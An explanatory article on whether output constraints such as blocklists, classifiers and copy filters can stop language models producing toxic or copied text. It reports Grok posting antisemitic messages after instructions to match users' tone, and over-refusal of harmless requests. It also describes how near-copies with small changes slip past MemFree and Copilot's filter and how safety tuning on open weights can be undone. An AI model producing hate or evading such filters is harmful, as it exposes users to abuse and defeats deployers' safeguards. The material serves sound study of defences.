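# Can output constraints stop language models from producing toxic or unwanted text?

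## How language models produce text and where it can be controlled

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and a separate procedure picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many translation tools, customer-service assistants and programs that summarise documents. Developers train the models on text from across the internet, which includes abuse, slurs and people's private details, and the models can reproduce these. To prevent this, a company can change the training text, train the model further, or control the output as the model generates it.

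### From probabilities to sentences

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands or more. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token has a probability above zero, including those that form offensive words.

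Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is so" and the model gives "kind" a probability of 0.45, "funny" 0.25, "loud" 0.20, "stupid" 0.04, and all other tokens together 0.06. Decoding is the procedure that turns such probabilities into text. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) surveys the many ways of doing this. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here "kind". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "stupid" comes up about once in 25 draws. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until it produces a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

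Two features of this loop matter for controlling it. First, small probabilities add up over many users. If 25 people each sample one continuation of the sentence about the neighbour, the chance that at least one of them sees "stupid" is about 64%. Second, ordinary decoding fixes each token before generating the rest of the sentence. After "stupid", the next token could be a full stop, or it could be "ly" followed by "generous", which would make the sentence a compliment.

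Welleck and colleagues assume that each user has some measure of how acceptable an output is, and they define an ideal procedure as one whose outputs follow that measure as closely as possible. They point out that nobody knows how to measure a user's idea of acceptability, so every method uses a stand-in, such as a list of banned words or a classifier's score.

### Where developers and deployers can step in

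The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers build language models in stages. They first collect and clean the training data, and can filter out harmful material as they do so. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples to predict text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or to refuse.

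Developers then tune the base model by training it further on chosen examples, or by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and therefore the probabilities it computes. In the invented sentence, tuning might lower the probability of "stupid" from 0.04 to 0.001.

The remaining place to control text is the output. An output constraint is any rule or procedure that limits what text can reach the user, during or after generation, without changing the model's weights. There are four kinds. Bans and fixed forms give forbidden text a probability of zero. For example, *Structured Output*, a manual page for the machine-learning toolkit Ludwig, describes a mask that the software applies to the scores at every step so that decoding can pick only tokens that fit the rule. Steering makes unwanted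 text less probable during generation, but not impossible. Checking passes the text to a second model or a set of rules, which can block it before the user sees it. Copy filters compare the output with existing text, such as the training data, and block passages that match.

Products often combine these controls. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, lists toolkits that restrict output to a pattern or a set of options, keep a chatbot away from chosen topics, or check the text after the model has finished.

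### Toxic text and text that is out of place

In most of this research, toxic text means rude, disrespectful or hateful text, such as insults, slurs or expressions of contempt for a group of people. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as toxic, but almost no company wants its product to address a customer that way.

Much of the text that deployers want to block is not toxic. A swear word that suits a crime novel does not belong in a reading app for six-year-olds. A home address is appropriate in a delivery firm's confirmation, but a chatbot that gives it to a stranger breaches someone's privacy. In *We Need Structured Output*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who build products on language models. One respondent described a chatbot for Airtel, an Indian telephone company, that should respond only on Airtel-related topics. Even a polite and accurate answer about Airtel's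 rival Jio would be a failure. Bengio and colleagues give a harder case, a question about the weaknesses of national defences against biological threats, where the same answer can educate a planner or inform an attacker.

The difference determines which constraint can help. A toxicity classifier would let through the home address and the answer about Jio, since neither is rude. A fixed rule can catch telephone numbers and email addresses because they have a recognisable format, but detecting an off-topic answer requires some judgement of its meaning. Some private data in a model's output comes from memorisation, the storing of particular training passages in the weights. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy technology in AI, describes filters on a model's inputs and outputs as an after-the-fact way to limit how much memorised material users can extract.

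### The case for working at the output

Most companies that use a language model did not build it. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and many businesses can use one only through an interface that the developer runs. Some developers let customers tune a model through that interface, but customers cannot clean the data it was trained on. Limited access also narrows the choice of constraints. Welleck and colleagues note that methods that act on individual tokens generally need the model's scores or probabilities, while most users now only send and receive text. These users can still check finished text, and they can use fixed forms where the vendor supports them. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) found that commercial vendors widely did.

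Rules also differ between products and countries. Public denial of the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a model for classifying text against a written policy, gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to identify posts about cheating. A product-review site would have no use for that rule, but it can use the same model weights with its own policy. Each deployer supplies its policy when the classifier runs and can revise it without retraining the model. A company that discovers a new slur in its assistant's replies can add the word to a blocklist in minutes, whereas changing the weights requires a training run and new tests.

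Instructing a model to avoid something does not guarantee that it will. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) collected 302 instructions that real users had given to AI assistants, containing 1,055 separate conditions, and used another model to judge the answers. GPT-4 missed at least one condition in over 21% of the instructions. In one example, the user asked for a Twitter post with no hashtags, and all four models tested included them. Those models are old and the failure rate is probably lower today, but an instruction still only shifts the probabilities of what a model writes. Banning every token that contains the hash sign would have guaranteed a post without hashtags.

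*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint on the mathematical limits of output rules, confirms that this kind of guarantee is possible for a finite list of banned phrases. A simple machine that reads the text one character at a time can check for all of them in as many steps as the text has characters. It blocks every text that contains a listed phrase and no others.

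Practitioners want such certainty. In autumn 2023, Liu and colleagues surveyed 51 people at one large technology company, who described 134 cases in which they needed to constrain a model's output. Some said that few-shot prompts (prompts that include worked examples) already gave them the right format fairly often, but that they would still greatly value a formal guarantee. Most cases concerned the output's form, such as a template, a fixed set of labels or a maximum length. Only 8.2% concerned leaving out particular terms, items or actions, including personal data, and 2.2% concerned staying on a topic. Most respondents expected the output to obey both kinds of rule exactly. The sample is small and comes from a single firm, so the percentages are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that much of the demand for constraints comes from the need for software to read the output, and less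 of it from concern about offensive language.

### The case against relying on it

An output constraint doesn't change what the model has learned. Blocking "stupid" in the invented sentence spreads its 4% probability over the other tokens, so any synonyms among them become slightly more likely. If the earlier text makes an insult likely, the model is still likely to produce one in different words after a single word is banned. The constraint also protects only the people whose text passes through it. Many developers publish their models' weights and cannot recall the copies. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the constraint, because it isn't part of the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that users can also undo safety tuning on these models, but that filtering the training data shows promise for making them harder to use for harm.

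A constraint must also identify the text it is meant to stop, so a team can write one only if it can define what an acceptable answer is. Liu and colleagues' respondents preferred buttons and menus for hard requirements that they could state objectively, and plain language for vague ones, such as "don't include offensive words". The prototype tool that Liu and colleagues later built could guarantee lists, multiple-choice answers and a standard data format, but it had no component for offensiveness. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study with 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education, similarly reports that people who evaluate language model products must assess qualities that depend on the context and are often hard to define.

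Amer and colleagues prove that precise definitions do not always solve this. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string of characters, an exact guard exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the rule forbids it, because the guard would itself be such an algorithm. No such algorithm exists for some rules, including a rule against every false statement of arithmetic and one against every program that would perform a harmful action when run. A guard that blocks everything forbidden under such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

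The theorem has a limited scope. Real systems limit output length, and an exact guard for such outputs always exists in principle, though no general method can construct it. The theorem also sets no minimum average error, so a guard can be very accurate in ordinary use. It does not cover offensiveness, which has no formal definition. Amer and colleagues draw the practical lesson that a deployer should state a rule about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a given use and kind of adversary. They add that overblocking can also harm people, since a guard may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needed.

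Bengio and colleagues rate filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they take extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. Data cleaning and tuning also face the problem of recognising harmful text. Whether a document is harmful depends on its context, filters on training data make errors, and human raters' approval is a flawed measure of good behaviour. For this reason, developers increasingly combine the methods by placing filters around a safety-trained model. It is still unsettled how much toxic and unwanted text each kind of output constraint stops, how much harmless text it also removes, and how much of the remaining unwanted text only better data and tuning can prevent.

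## How often models produce toxic text, and what prompts it

In the first large measurement, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five language models the openings of about 100,000 sentences from the web and scored the continuations for toxicity. All five were base models without the tuning that today's assistants receive, so the rates are out of date. Researchers still use the study's prompts and its two measures of toxicity, and it is also a good source on where toxic output comes from.

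### Scoring the worst of 25 continuations

The sentences came from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then cut every sentence in half and kept the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were toxic on their own and about 77,000 were not.

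Each model sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, so it indicates how bad the worst output is likely to be. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If a test had two prompts, and their worst continuations scored 0.3 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.6 and the toxicity probability 0.5.

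The table gives the toxicity probabilities. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are early OpenAI models. CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, takes its writing style from a special token at the start of the text. Gehman and colleagues tested it with the tokens for web pages and Wikipedia.

| Model | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
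| GPT-3 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web token | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia token | 0.44 | 0.82 |

GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 after non-toxic prompts and 0.75 after toxic ones. A toxic prompt therefore made toxic output much more likely, but around half of the non-toxic prompts also led to at least one toxic continuation.

At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences, because half of the 100,000 sentences were, by design, toxic as a whole, but only 22,000 of the prompts were toxic. Prompts taken at random from the web would probably have led to lower rates of toxic text.

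For 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic. The harmless-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a stock phrase, as in "So, I'm starting to think she's full", which has a familiar vulgar ending. Swearing in a prompt also made swearing in GPT-2's continuation more likely, though the correlation was weak (0.17). Gehman and colleagues suggest this happens because models tend to copy the wording of their input.

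The models also produced toxic text without a prompt. The researchers started each model with only the marker that opens a text, generated 10,000 snippets, and repeatedly drew random groups of them to find the worst toxicity score in each group. In groups of 100, the worst score averaged above 0.5 for all five models, and GPT-2's averaged 0.65. A group of 25 GPT-2 snippets had a 33% chance of containing at least one toxic snippet.

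Larger models were not less toxic. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many weights as the GPT-2 version in the table, and its results are almost the same. A GPT-2 version nearly three times as large as the one in the table matched it when given prompts, but without a prompt its toxicity probability was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the smaller version. Gehman and colleagues call the effect of size minor, which fits the prompted results better than the unprompted ones.

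### From one answer to a million

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. If each answer is toxic with probability p, and the answers are independent of each other, the probability that n answers are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one is toxic is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, roughly one snippet in 60 was toxic (p ≈ 0.016), and the probability that a group of 25 snippets contained at least one toxic snippet was 0.33.

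With prompts, the calculation is less exact because p varies from prompt to prompt. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would mean that 2.6% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. If some prompts nearly always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the share could be close to 48%. The formula flattens out as p rises, so uneven risks can only raise the average, which makes 2.6% the minimum for non-toxic prompts. The minimum for toxic prompts is about 8%. Studies that report only toxicity probability therefore leave the share of toxic continuations quite uncertain.

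The same arithmetic applies to a product with many users. If an assistant gives a toxic answer once in 1,000, a user who asks 25 questions has a 2.5% chance of seeing one, but a million answers will contain about 1,000. If the rate is one in 100,000, a developer who checks 1,000 answers before launch has only a 1% chance of finding a toxic one. A million answers would still contain about ten, and the chance of there being none is roughly one in 22,000. A company can thus truthfully report that its tests found no toxic answers, even though some of its users later receive them.

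### Toxic text in the training data

To find the source of the toxicity, Gehman and colleagues then ran Perspective API over OpenWebText and the corpus OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. Each consists of about 8 million documents linked on Reddit. They found that 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus (around 340,000) were toxic. OpenAI had already used a blocklist to exclude sexually explicit and offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) from GPT-2's corpus.

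This shows that a blocklist can leave a lot of toxic text behind, but not that the blocklist was useless. OpenAI collected its corpus over a different period, the two corpora overlap by only about 29%, and the study has no score for GPT-2's corpus before filtering. Some of the toxic text that remained had an obvious origin, since at least 63,000 documents in GPT-2's corpus had also been linked on subreddits that Reddit banned or restricted. Overall, though, Gehman and colleagues think both corpora may simply reflect the natural rate of toxic text online, which earlier research put at roughly 0.1% to 3%.

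The models evidently had toxic text to learn from, but it is harder to establish whether that text caused their toxic output. GPT-1, the most toxic of the five, was trained on a collection of books in which 9.1% of sampled sentences were toxic. This is consistent with toxic training text causing toxic output, but the figure is a share of sentences while the other two are shares of whole documents, so they can be compared only roughly.

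Without a prompt, CTRL wrote clearly less toxic text with the Wikipedia token than with the web token. Most of the difference disappeared when Gehman and colleagues added prompts from the web. According to their appendix, CTRL learned from many collections, including OpenWebText, and the token only selects among them, so both versions have the same weights. The comparison is therefore evidence that the same model can write more or less toxic text depending on what comes first. Gehman and colleagues instead treat it as a sign that models acquire toxicity from their training data, and they describe the Wikipedia version as trained on Wikipedia alone, which contradicts their appendix.

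The paper's trial of remedies provides better evidence. Further training on very clean documents made GPT-2 less toxic, and further training on toxic documents made it more toxic. The model and method were the same in both cases, so the difference in the text must explain the result. This does not show how much of GPT-2's original rate of toxic output came from the toxic 4.3% of its corpus. Measuring that would require training the same model from scratch with and without those documents, which Gehman and colleagues did not do. They claim only that toxic web text likely enables models to produce toxic output, and they leave open whether GPT-2 had memorised some of the abuse it produced.

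### Hate without slurs

Perspective API responds strongly to swearwords and slurs, so tests that rely on it can miss contempt in polite language. For example, a claim that members of some minority cannot be trusted with money contains no word that a filter would ban. *ToxiGen* (2022) introduced a test set for this implicit hate, with over 274,000 machine-written sentences that mention 13 minority groups. According to *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023), GPT-3 wrote the sentences from examples, and a classifier guided the decoding to make many of them hard to classify.

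For each minority group, ToxiGen contains similar numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, so a classifier that reacts to a group's name alone will wrongly flag many of the harmless ones. People who judged a subset of the sentences mistook 90.5% of the machine-written ones for human writing. Further training on ToxiGen also improved hate-speech classifiers' performance on three collections of human-written text. ToxiGen shows that a base model could already write implicit hate fluently and in bulk by 2022, but it does not measure how often a model produces such text in ordinary use.

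Current chatbots can show similar but milder prejudices. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance, and less likely to associate them with warmth. These associations can all be expressed without offensive words. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, borrows some of ToxiGen's prompts for this reason, and uses another language model as the judge instead of Perspective API.

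### What developers report about tuned assistants

A base model continues a hateful opening, whereas a tuned assistant can treat it as part of a request and decline or answer civilly. In the system card for GPT-4 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI compared the version it launched in 2023 with an early version that was tuned to follow instructions but had minimal safety measures. OpenAI acknowledged that the early version could produce hate speech, discriminatory language and incitement to violence. The launch version was much safer in most cases. Learning to follow instructions evidently did not make the early version safe.

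Researchers have adapted the older tests to such models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses Perspective API to score text from base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives 1,200 of the toxic prompts from 2020 to ordinary tuned models and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It repeats the test with neutral instructions, instructions that forbid toxic text and instructions that encourage it, because an assistant's output depends on its instructions as well as its weights. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the original measurements on GPT-2.

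Developers mostly report a different measure, the share of safe answers to requests that break their rules. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported harmless answers to 98.76% of such requests, all single messages in English. If the failures were independent, 25 such requests would have a 27% chance of at least one harmful answer. This figure is not comparable to GPT-2's 33% without a prompt, because GPT-2 produced abuse unasked, while Anthropic's testers asked for forbidden content from across its usage policy, of which hate speech is only a part.

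Newer models do not always have higher harmless rates. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a rate of 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports high harmless rates and overall results comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models, which matters because an assistant could score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions at the start of each conversation improved the results further.

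OpenAI now uses harder safety tests because scores near 100% are of little use for measuring progress. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it built test conversations around real cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. It tested the model without the product's additional safeguards, so the scores reflect the model's weights more than any output constraint. GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety tests. Its score for hate was lower on requests that combined text and images, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reports that the new model refuses fewer harmless requests.

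OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are not representative of average use. Determined users can still get harmful text from tuned models. To measure this risk, OpenAI counts a model as successful over n attempts only if all n answers are safe. Toxicity probability measures the opposite outcome, the chance that at least one of several answers is toxic.

None of these percentages measures how often an assistant insults an ordinary user who has asked for nothing hateful. That rate is probably far below GPT-2's one snippet in 60, since current assistants seldom fail even when asked for forbidden content. It is hard to measure, because a test built from hard cases overstates it and a small sample of ordinary conversations would likely contain no failures.

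### Public failures and independent tests

Companies have also discovered failures after launch. The Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, a web summary of the 2020 study, describes Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 Twitter chatbot that began posting hate speech less than 24 hours after its release. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the bot. The update, which was active for about 16 hours, had restored old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not be afraid to offend, among other things. This led Grok to echo extremist users. xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause, removed the old code and reworked the system.

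If xAI's account is right, a few sentences of instructions were enough to make Grok write text that it otherwise seldom produced. The model's weights must still have allowed it to. Better tuning might have made Grok resist the instructions, and a check on finished posts could have caught the messages whatever their cause.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested Grok and five other assistants soon afterwards. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) draws on more than 25,000 chats, which both people and AI systems assessed. Tom's Guide reported that Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80. Particle.news' digest *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Google's Gemini and 31 for Llama.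 It dates the tests to August to October 2025, so Grok's low score came after xAI's repair.

The ADL measured how well each assistant recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were hateful. An assistant could also lose points for summarising a conspiracy theory neutrally. *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, reports that Grok sometimes generated harmful narratives and sometimes failed to reject them. The index also covers hostility to Zionism, and people disagree about where political criticism ends and antisemitism begins. The ranking is a year old, and several of the companies have since replaced the models behind their assistants.

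Language also matters. When the ADL later compared answers in English and Persian, the most widely used chatbots all did worse in Persian at identifying and rejecting antisemitism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. A high harmless rate from an English-only test, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.1, may therefore not hold in other languages.

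## Copying from training data, and filters that block copies

A language model may produce abuse by regurgitation, which means repeating a passage from its training text verbatim or nearly so. A developer could block this by indexing the training text and rejecting any output that matches. The filter would not catch imitation, where the model composes a new insult in a style it has learned from many documents, because there is no source passage to match.

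### Is toxic output copied?

Gehman and colleagues mention copying only as a possibility. GPT-2 still produced some toxic text after further training on clean documents. They suggest that models "may be" memorising the toxicity in their training data, or that toxic examples affect models more strongly in training and are harder to unlearn. They did not trace any toxic output to a training document, and a limited search found no study that did.

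The closest work estimates which training documents made toxic text more likely. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a given text would change if one training example counted slightly more. They trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText and scored each training example for its influence on toxic completions. They then deleted the most influential examples and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

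If a few stored passages supplied most of the abuse, deleting the right 10% should have removed much more of it. But the scores may have picked out the wrong examples. Coalson and colleagues think they did, because common words and punctuation gave harmless documents high scores, and a version that scores individual tokens worked much better. They also took their toxic completions from the 2020 test set, because Pythia's own toxic output was too rare and too uniform to use. The experiment therefore does not show whether Pythia copied anything.

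Some evidence suggests that models imitate toxic text rather than copy it. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020) used GPT-2 to generate a million short texts, both hateful and harmless. The hateful ones had the slang and hashtags of the examples they were modelled on, but they scored low on a standard measure of shared wording, which the researchers took as a sign that the text was new. However, a low score rules out copying only from the texts in the comparison. Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025 also look more like imitation, since xAI blamed instructions to match the tone of posts that users had just written.

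Testing directly whether a model copied its output requires the full training data, which most developers keep secret. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021), for example, studied GPT-2 without its training data and so could not trace any output to a document. The data for OLMo, a family of open models, is public. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to search all of it, trillions of tokens, for exact matches with a model's answer. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which starts at each token in the answer and finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training text. It then discards runs that lie inside longer ones, scores the rest by how rare their words are, and retrieves the documents that contain them.

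*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which used OLMoTrace, reports little verbatim overlap between a large OLMo model's answers to moral questions and its training data. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's written reasoning and only 1% in its decisions. The same search would work on toxic answers, but short matches would be weak evidence of copying from a particular document. GPT-2's continuations in the 2020 test had at most 20 tokens, and many insults are shorter. A model that completes "she's full" with the familiar vulgar ending has learned a common phrase that appears in many documents.

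### How researchers measure memorisation

The usual test for copying splits 100 consecutive tokens from a training document into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The researcher gives the model the prefix and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the suffix. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the field's minimum for a valid match. A run of five words can easily match by coincidence.

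This test misses some memorised text, because greedy decoding gives only one continuation and a single different comma counts as a failure. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the probability that a model will produce the suffix when it samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix, although its greedy continuation was slightly different. Also counting two near-identical continuations raised the chance to 36%. When near-copies counted, the share of tested Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

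The test can also count text that the model never memorised, since a good model can predict a stock phrase or a standard list without having stored the passage. Researchers therefore need a control set of similar passages that were not in the model's training data. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. They gave the model a 50-token prefix from each passage and counted exact matches.

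| Length of suffix | Match rate, passages in the training data | Match rate, unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent copying at 10 tokens is therefore no more than the model's match rate on text outside its training data. At 50 tokens, the only match on supposedly unseen text was a passage that turned out to be in the training data.

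To decide whether a particular passage is memorised, the researchers compare its probability with those of N unseen passages:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a probability) / (N + 1)

If a passage ranks above all 5,000 controls, p is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. A researcher who claims memorisation only when p is at most 1% will wrongly flag no more than 1% of unseen passages on average. This holds only if the controls resemble the passages being tested. For toxic text, the controls would have to be equally abusive posts from the same kind of forum, written after the training data's cutoff date.

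A model may be very unlikely to output a passage it has memorised, and an output filter only has to deal with text that realistically comes out. The same researchers compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by its author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

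Researchers disagree over whether an exact match proves that the passage was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested this by removing memorised passages from the training data and retraining the models. When the researchers removed only exact 50-token matches, the new models still completed 40% to 48% of the passages. Cooper and colleagues object that near-duplicates remained in the data. The results fit this objection, because the share fell to 1% to 2% when the researchers removed matches as short as five tokens.

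According to *ParaPO* (2025), which describes a way to train models to copy less, larger models memorise more, and all models memorise text more readily if it recurs in the training data. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce a hateful slogan or manifesto that people have reposted thousands of times than an insult that appeared once.

### How a copy filter works

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a copy filter, MemFree, that acts during decoding. It works in four steps:

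1. Before anyone uses the model, the developer indexes the runs of ten consecutive tokens in the training text.
2. At each step of generation, decoding proposes a token.
3. The filter joins this token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting run of ten.
4. If the run is in the index, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and decoding picks another. If not, the token stays and generation continues.

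A filter that blocks a harmless copy can make a new insult more likely. Suppose the filter blocks any run of six tokens that appears in the training text, and that text contains "My new neighbour is so kind". In the earlier example, the filter would block "kind", which had a probability of 0.45. The other tokens would share that probability in proportion to their own, so "funny" would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 and "stupid" from 0.04 to 0.07.

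The index must be small enough to search at every step. Ippolito and colleagues stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored run but occasionally matches one that was not stored, so it can block an original phrase by mistake. To save more space, they indexed only runs that were repeated in the training text, because models are less likely to memorise the others. The index for the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, then took up 1.6 gigabytes, instead of the 40.5 needed to index every run. With the smaller index, a model could still copy a passage that occurred only once.

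A filter that blocks short runs of matching text also blocks common phrases, while one that blocks only long runs lets shorter copies through. A developer could instead check each finished answer and generate a new one whenever it matches the training text. This fails if the model has memorised a passage so strongly that every attempt reproduces it. A check that only compares the whole answer with the training text also misses answers that begin as a copy and then diverge.

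### Near-copies that pass the filter

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a set of open models trained on the Pile, with sizes from 125 million to 6 billion weights. They gave the models 50-token prefixes from the Pile and compared the continuations with the originals. The filter made memorised continuations much less similar to the originals at every model size, and it had little effect when a model was not copying.

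Some continuations were still copies by any ordinary standard. When the filter blocked one token, the next most probable was often a misspelling, a different punctuation mark or "&" in place of "and", and the model then continued the memorised passage. After such a change, the model can usually copy nine more tokens before the next one would complete a ten-token match with the index. Five changed tokens can therefore be enough to let a 50-token passage through.

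A filter in a commercial product had the same weakness. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. The researchers gave Copilot unaltered passages that recur often in the Pile. Some of its suggestions continued the passages almost word for word, with small errors or changes in capitals and spacing, and the filter did not block them. Users could also deliberately get near-copies past the filter. GitHub may well have changed it since.

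Looser matching would catch more of these copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when names in a longer piece of code were changed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first. Each new name breaks the code into short fragments that many documents share. Comparing sets of fingerprints computed from the code is far less sensitive to such changes, because it does not need an unbroken match. But a looser filter also needs a similarity threshold, and Ippolito and colleagues found that theirs probably both missed near-copies and flagged text that people would not consider copied.

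### Anchored Decoding

A developer can also limit copying without an index, by comparing two models. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a "risky" model, whose mixed training data may include copyrighted books, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. If the risky model gives a token a very high probability and the safe model does not, the risky model may be reproducing memorized text. The method then moves the probabilities towards those of the safe model.

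It measures the difference between two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the set that decoding will use and s is the safe model's, the divergence is:

D(p ‖ s) = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / s(token))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if p and s agree, and it grows as p gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under s. At each step, the method finds the p closest to the risky model's probabilities r for which D(p ‖ s) stays within a budget for that step. The solution is a weighted blend:

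p(token) ∝ s(token)^w × r(token)^(1 − w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If r is already within the budget, w is 0 and the risky model's probabilities apply unchanged. Otherwise, the software raises w until the divergence equals the budget.

The step budgets also limit how far two models can diverge over a whole text. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that text is a sum over its tokens. The divergence between the models' distributions over whole texts is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each step. If the step budgets add up to at most K, the total divergence is also at most K. With a budget of 1 per token and a limit of 200 tokens, K is 200.

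The two models agree at many steps, so the method carries any unused part of each token's budget forward to later tokens. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt contains tokens to which the risky model assigns a much higher probability than the safe one does, as the opening of a famous novel might. This makes the method strictest at the start of an answer, where He and colleagues found that most copying begins.

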